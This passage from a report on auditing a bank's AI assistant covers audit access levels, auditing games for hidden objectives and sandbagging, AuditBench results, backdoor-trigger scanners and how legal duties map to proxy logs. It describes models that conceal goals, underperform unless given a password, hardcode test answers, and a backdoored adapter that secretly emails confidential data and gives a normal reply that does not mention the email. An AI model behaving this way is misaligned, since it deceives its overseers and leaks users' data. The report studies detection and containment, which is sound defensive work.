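Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into four main levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Standard tests, and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
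| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of the model's internal activity, and training that brings out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision |

They argue against relying on the black-box level for several reasons. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the fault in place. And when a system includes filters, an outside auditor cannot examine them separately from the model, and so cannot tell whether a clean answer from the bank's assistant came from a sound model or from a bad one behind a good filter.

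*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work however the system is built, and give direct evidence of what the system does in use. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The bank should test its complete system from outside, because that is what staff and customers will use. To support a claim about the weights, it should also test the model with the proxy's filters switched off and then examine the model's internal activity.

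A provider that refuses to hand over its weights can still offer much of this. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the provider's model but cannot copy it. The bank already has its assistant's weights, but it lacks outside-the-box access to the two companies that trained them, which is where evidence of poisoned data would be.

### Audits in which somebody knows the answer

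Researchers can measure how well audits work by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective that was a form of reward hacking. Three of four teams of auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

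*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest, in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. The auditing team had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging.

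The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Probes worked better than the black-box methods and correctly indicated deception in one model. They also raised false alarms, some caused by harmless habits such as overusing double negatives.

In the next phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models for up to 80 more hours of staff time. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models were doing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that conceal their abilities for other reasons. The game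 also had only one auditing team and five models, too few to establish a general success rate.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only praise to Anthropic researchers, and another is leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every version not to confess its behaviour. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

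| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote varied openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that got the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that supplied the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
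| Steering of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods were all black-box, although a service that accepts only chat messages would not allow all of them. White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those.

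This means that the agent often failed to use what the internal tools revealed, not that access to the weights is useless, since anyone with the weights can also use every black-box method. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The tools detected activity related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. A stronger agent might do better, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

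Success also varied widely with the behaviour and how the model had learned it. The agent had 64 runs for each behaviour, spread over the four models that had it. Through ordinary chat, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of the 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Across all the tools, it succeeded in about half of its runs on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses carried no penalty, the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

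Suppose that 100 models out of 10,000 have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds it 58 per cent of the time and never flags a model without it. The audit would catch 58 models and pass 9,942, of which 42 would have the hidden behaviour. A clean audit would therefore reduce the bank's risk of having such a model from one in 100 to about one in 237. With the 22 per cent success rate, the risk would fall only to about one in 128. Repeating the audit would help less than these figures suggest, because repeated attempts tend to miss the same behaviours.

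### Searching the model for its trigger

The bank can also look for signs that a backdoor leaves inside a model. Microsoft has built a scanner for this that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on three signs:

- Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research paper behind the scanner, reports that simple prompting can often make a model reveal whole examples, including the trigger.
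- A trigger takes over the model's attention, so that the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the answer much more predictable.
- Partial or altered versions of a trigger often work, which leaves the scanner with less to search.

Predictability has a standard measure called entropy. If $q_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token, the entropy is

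$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

With eight equally likely tokens, the entropy $H$ is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token certain, $H$ falls to zero. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, scores them by signs such as this drop, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, with and without planted backdoors. It says the scanner is effective and raises few false alarms, but its announcement gives no rates. The scanner needs the model's files, so our bank could use it, but a bank that rents a closed model could not. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can produce many different programs, so the entropy may not collapse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports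 that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with this kind of backdoor.

Triggers based on a subject are a further difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model will reveal its trigger if it generates enough text. Its test model had a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without being given a question was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the sampling idea, not the whole scanner, and used one model, but it suggests that memorisation may reveal little about a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase.

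Researchers do better when they already know either the trigger or the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied known triggers that made English-language prompts continue in French or German. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, these patterns did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not have disabled the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the investigator knows what the backdoor does, and tried to work out which situation sets it off. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

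A hit from the scanner would be valuable because the bank could test the suspected trigger. If the scanner found nothing, the bank could say that it had looked for a fixed phrase with a predictable effect and found none. That would be useful to an auditor, but it is a narrower claim than saying the model has no backdoor.

### Stopping the transfer without finding the cause

If the bank can't rule out a backdoor, it can still limit what one could do. In September 2026, Red Hat, a business-software company, published a demonstration of how much this can achieve. The demonstration used an assistant for a pharmaceutical laboratory, built from a small open-weight model and an adapter, a file of extra weights that loads on top of the model. The adapter was only 35 megabytes and contained a backdoor. When a user pasted in confidential data about a drug, the assistant emailed it to an outside address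 and then gave a normal reply that did not mention the email.

The security firm Origin first demonstrated this behaviour, and Red Hat reproduced it with four prompts. The model handled all four properly without the adapter. With the adapter, it still sent an ordinary email to a colleague and answered a public question correctly, but it leaked the data in both confidential prompts.

The trigger was ordinary laboratory language, so there was no secret phrase for a scanner to find. A million tests with public questions could all have missed the backdoor, but a few realistic prompts with invented confidential data would have exposed it if someone had checked the tool calls as well as the replies. Red Hat recommends such tests before an adapter goes into use.

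A rule at the boundary could stop the theft without any test. If the assistant may send email only to addresses inside the company, the rule blocks the leak but still allows the message to a colleague. Nobody has to know that the adapter is responsible, or even that there is a backdoor. Red Hat argues that defenders should watch for actions like this leak instead of trying to detect malice in the weights.

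Red Hat argued for the block but did not test it. All the data were invented, and the email tool in the demonstration only wrote to a local file. Red Hat's published network policy restricts traffic coming into the model's server, but the stolen data would have been going out. A rule on outgoing connections would stop the assistant from contacting an unknown server directly, but it might not be enough for email, because a company's mail server has to reach the outside world and a message sent through it looks like any other connection. The bank would want its proxy to check the recipient's address in the tool call before the email leaves. Red Hat also sells the platform it recommends for enforcing its controls, though most of its advice would apply to other products.

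Some of that advice is about keeping the adapter out. The serving program vLLM has a setting that lets callers load an adapter into a running server. It is off by default and meant for local development, and Red Hat tells companies never to switch it on in production. The check of signed model files would miss an adapter loaded this way.

Besides preventing a loss, a blocked email gives the bank a request that triggers the behaviour, which months of clean tests might not have supplied. The bank could send that request to the model with and without the adapter to find out which file causes the behaviour. It would still not know which weights were responsible, or what else the adapter might do in situations that have not yet come up. Until it knows, removing the adapter is safer than relying on the email rule alone.

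### When the harm looks like permitted work

The email rule works because the laboratory's assistant has no good reason to write to outsiders, but the bank's assistant sends replies to customers. Suppose a backdoor adds details of one customer's finances to a letter for another customer, who is the attacker's accomplice. The letter would pass a check of the recipient's address, which matches the one on file, and a check that the adviser asked for a letter. A filter for account numbers would also miss the leak if the letter only mentioned that a named neighbour had fallen behind on his mortgage.

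A model can do harm using only the actions it is permitted to take. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The classifier scores well on the bank's test data, but it has a backdoor that approves anyone who makes a tiny change to the application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The company sells this secret to people who would otherwise be refused. A proxy would detect only a valid application and an approval, and it cannot block approvals because approving loans is part of the classifier's job.

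The bank could limit its losses by capping the size of loan the classifier may approve alone. It could also build its own simpler model and have staff review every case where the two disagree. That would catch absurd-looking approvals, such as a large loan to someone with no income. Approvals for applicants who only just fail the bank's criteria would be much harder to spot, and they would cost the bank money only if enough of those borrowers failed to repay.

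The proxy could also disrupt such a backdoor without detecting it. If the signal is in the last digits of the loan amount, the proxy could round every amount to the nearest thousand pounds before the classifier receives it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general defence, which adds random noise to the input. This defence works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A trainer who expects the rounding can put the signal in the applicant's address instead. Noise strong enough to destroy every possible signal could make the classifier useless for honest applicants.

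## Which duties in law and standards can a proxy meet?

The main AI laws and standards call for particular pieces of evidence, such as a log, a test report or a description of the training data. They do not demand proof that a model has no backdoor, which the bank cannot give. The proxy can supply some of the evidence. How much of the rest the bank has to find depends on what it uses the assistant for and whether the law treats the bank as a provider.

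### When the EU AI Act applies

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An assistant that drafts replies to complaints is probably outside both. If mortgage advisers start using it to assess whether applicants can repay, it becomes a high-risk system, although nobody has changed the weights or the proxy. The proxy may be unable to distinguish the two uses, because in both an adviser pastes in a customer's letter and asks a question.

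Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 12, on record-keeping, now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, as do Articles 10, 11, 14, 15 and 26. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on the same dates.

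Articles 53 and 55 cover general-purpose models, such as the one the bank downloaded. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Under the Act, a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if nobody else uses it. The bank commissioned the fine-tuning, chose the serving software and built the proxy, so it is probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer. If the assistant becomes high-risk, the bank will have to document the training data, though it took no part in either training run.

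A bank that bought a finished system would at first be only a deployer. Under Article 25, it would become the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or repurposed another system for a high-risk use.

Becoming the provider of the underlying model is a separate matter. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models deal with companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough test, the guidelines compare the computing power $C$ used for the modification with that used for the original training:

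$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the first company trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Fine-tuning that model on a million letters of 500 tokens each takes about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$, and the job would have to be 10,000 times larger to reach the threshold of a third of the original. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure can use a threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ operations instead, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model has systemic risk. The supplier is far below both, as the bank would be if it did this fine-tuning itself.

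A company above the threshold has to meet Article 53 only for its modification, for example by documenting the new training data. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model has learned. A training run far too small to make a company a new provider was enough to put the widow's letter into the weights. The bank has to rely on data-protection law and its contract with the supplier to deal with that letter.

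### Standards and guidance outside the Act

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. Its annex of controls covers the lifecycle (including validation, deployment, monitoring and event logs) and data (including acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation). An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not a particular set of weights. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy this kind of framework even if its deployed agent has no meaningful runtime controls. Conversely, a bank with a strict proxy could fail the controls on data.

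NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sorts the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A proxy can help with some of its outcomes, such as monitoring a system in production and being able to switch it off. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers the security of models and data as well as running systems.

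The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are more concrete because they list what an auditor should inspect at a company that trains models.

For banks, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published twelve final, non-binding practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight cover the lifecycle: risk assessment, choice of technology, data governance, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers.

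SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US banking agencies in April 2026. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, the gateway vendor XSOC correctly said that this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. A footnote excludes them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide which controls are appropriate through its ordinary risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that these systems remain subject to the general expectations on banks, and that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use them.

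XSOC Corp is less accurate about what the guidance requires. It calls an automatic score for every answer an instance of "effective challenge", one of the principles in SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who have the independence to criticise a model and the standing to get it changed. The score could give those experts useful data, but it lacks the independence and standing that the definition requires.

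### The duties and their evidence

| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence required | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: data governance | Provider of a high-risk system | Origin, preparation and suitability of the data; checks for bias | Training pipeline |
| Article 11: technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Design, training methods, signed and dated test reports | Training pipeline, weights, organisation |
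| Article 12: logs | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic records of events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Proxy, plus a record of the weights in use |
| Article 14: human oversight | Provider of a high-risk system | Means to override and stop the system; information that overseers need | Proxy, organisation |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider of a high-risk system | Test results; protection against poisoning and hostile inputs | Weights, training pipeline; proxy for hostile inputs |
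| Article 26: use | Deployer of a high-risk system | Logs for at least six months, competent overseers, monitoring | Proxy, organisation |
| Article 72: monitoring after release | Provider of a high-risk system | A plan, and analysis of performance over the system's life | Proxy for usage, organisation for outcomes |
| Article 53: general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Records of training and evaluation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Training pipeline, weights, organisation |
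| Article 55: systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluations, attack tests, incident reports, security of the model | Weights, organisation; proxy for some incidents |
| ISO/IEC 42001: lifecycle controls | Organisation that adopts the standard | Validation results, deployment plans, event logs | Weights, organisation; proxy for logs |
| ISO/IEC 42001: data controls | Organisation that adopts the standard | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data | Training pipeline |
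| NIST framework | Nobody; voluntary | Risk assessments, test results, monitoring, a means of switching off | All four |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Model provider under audit | Signed weights, training-job logs, attack tests, independent audits | Training pipeline, weights, organisation |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mostly those with over $30 billion in assets; not enforceable | Validation, comparison with outcomes, documentation | Weights, organisation; proxy for usage |
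| Financial Stability Board practices | Financial institutions; voluntary | Risk assessments, data controls, tests, oversight, supplier checks | All four |

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from preparing technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the required summary.

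### What Article 12 requires of a log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page shows. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*. XSOC Corp also claims that the article requires logs to be timestamped, verifiable by national authorities and tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks a log can detect a later alteration, but the article contains no such general requirement.

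The article requires specific log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance handbook by the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly lists those contents as a minimum for every high-risk system.

The bank may still want a tamper-evident log, since an auditor can put little trust in records that an administrator could quietly rewrite. The usual method links each entry $e_i$ to everything before it through a hash function $H$:

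$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

If an administrator changes entry 500, every hash from that entry onwards changes. The administrator could recompute them all, so the bank has to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, which can later expose the substitution. By XSOC Corp's own figures, signing 1,000 entries a second would take about 1.4 per cent of one processor core, and even ten times that would be small. But the method cannot reveal events that the proxy never recorded, or detect entries that were false when recorded.

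A proxy log also falls short of Article 12 on substantial modifications because it does not show whether the weights have changed, so the bank has to add the file hashes from its serving software. A usage record like PayPal's would do little to help identify risks. For that, the bank would also want the tool calls, the rules that blocked them and the names of the people who approved exceptions.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and a high-risk system share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. The bank's log might show that an adviser approved a letter after four seconds, but not that she thought a colleague had already checked it. It is debatable whether the law requires records of such details, because Article 12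 requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

### Human intervention

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can disregard or reverse its output and stop it. A proxy can refuse further requests and hold a tool call until somebody approves it. But the stop has to leave the system in a safe state, and it would not if it came between a debit and the matching credit. The bank's payments software would need a way to finish or undo the transfer.

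The overseers must also understand the system's limits and resist trusting it too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Evidence of compliance is in training records, staffing plans and conversations with the overseers.

The Financial Stability Board strengthened its advice on this point after consulting on a draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final practices call for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A proxy can enforce a trigger that depends on facts in the tool call, such as the size of a payment. The trigger also affects how much time a reviewer has for each case. One reviewer approving 400 letters in a seven-hour day would have about a minute for each, but would have 21 minutes for each if only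 the 20 letters that offered compensation needed approval. The proxy could enforce either rule, but somebody at the bank has to judge which letters can safely go out unread.

Triggers also go out of date. The final report warns, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. The bank's proxy could refuse any tool not on the approved list, so that no new tool comes into use until somebody has reviewed the triggers. In one of the report's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reports. Tool permissions could have blocked both actions, but the insurer learned of the weakness by testing the agents.

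### Monitoring in use

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The proxy can count requests, refusals and how often a person overrules the assistant. Suppose advisers overrule 2 per cent of the assistant's credit assessments in March and 9 per cent in April. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the cause could be a new version of the model, a change in the applicants, or a manager who told staff to be stricter.

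The bank has to compare the assessments with what happened to the loans to find out whether they were right. SR 26-2 calls this outcomes analysis and describes it for conventional models. The outcomes may take years to appear, and they appear in the bank's loan records, not at the proxy. The proxy can make the comparison possible by attaching the loan's reference number to each logged answer. Even then, the bank will never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

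### Training data and model evaluation

Article 10 requires the provider to know where its training data came from, how they were prepared and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The widow wrote her letter to dispute a mortgage. Traffic through the proxy doesn't show that the letter later became training data, unless the assistant happens to quote it.

The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines show what an auditor can do with access to the trainer's records. The auditor gets a full list of the models the company developed or modified during the period and checks it against the logs of training jobs. A job with no matching model on the list could be an undocumented run. The auditor then samples models and looks for evidence that each went through attack tests, privacy evaluations and bias assessments before release. The guidelines also call for signed, version-controlled weights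 and a record linking each model to the code that produced it.

When an audit finds a fault, the guidelines call for a correction at the appropriate level, which may mean retraining the model, curating the data or tightening access to the infrastructure. If the fault is in the supplier's data, a new rule at the bank's proxy would not meet the guidelines.

Whether a proxy can help meet an evaluation duty depends on whether the duty covers a system or a model. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, so the bank can test its assistant with the proxy in place, and a filter that stops hostile inputs counts towards the result. But the article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, and an input filter addresses neither. Article 55 covers models, so the provider has to run evaluations and attack tests on the model itself, not on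 one customer's filtered system.

SR 26-2 does not cover the bank's assistant, but its account of how limits on use relate to testing is sensible. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, and a proxy can do both. These controls reduce the risk in the meantime, but the bank still has to validate the model.

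The guidance also says that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. It still includes understanding the vendor's design and development data, and continuing to monitor the results, as part of sound practice.

### What the bank can prove, and what it has to ask for

The bank can use its proxy's records to show who made each logged request, which tools the assistant called, what the rules blocked and who approved the exceptions. It can also show that it kept these records for the required six months, or for any longer period set by other rules, and that the stop control worked when staff tested it. Because the bank runs its own serving software, it can add hashes of the files it loaded. This evidence covers most of the technical requirements of Articles 12 and 26, provided that all traffic goes through the proxy.

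Almost everything about the fine-tuning has to come from the supplier. For a high-risk system, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The bank would be wise to have such a contract even for an assistant that only drafts letters. The contract should require the supplier to report every change to the model, keep customer data out of the training set unless the bank has approved it, and allow inspections. It should also settle who pays for retraining if a regulator objects to the data, or if a court treats the weights as an unlawful copy, as the Munich court did.

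The documents should include a list of data sources, the filtering rules, a signed record of each training step, and test reports that identify the exact files by hash. These would give the bank much of what it needs for Article 11, but the supplier wrote them and could have left something out.

Inspection can catch some omissions. The bank could search the supplier's dataset for its customers' names and addresses, which would have found the widow's letter. It could compare the training-job logs with the signed records to look for extra runs. It could also repeat the fine-tuning and compare the weights, although this check, like *Proof-of-Learning*, could miss a small amount of undeclared data.

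The bank can learn much less from the company that trained the original model. It downloaded the weights without negotiating a contract, and it has no right to inspect the data. If the model is open-source and has no systemic risk, Article 53 guarantees the bank little more than the public summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template, that summary lists the main datasets and the largest internet domains from which the developer collected text, so one customer's letter would not appear in it.

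The bank can therefore support at most part of its third claim to its auditors, that no customer records went into the training. With a good contract and a thorough inspection, it can say that it searched the supplier's fine-tuning data for all its current and former customers on a given date and found none. It has no comparable evidence for the original training run.
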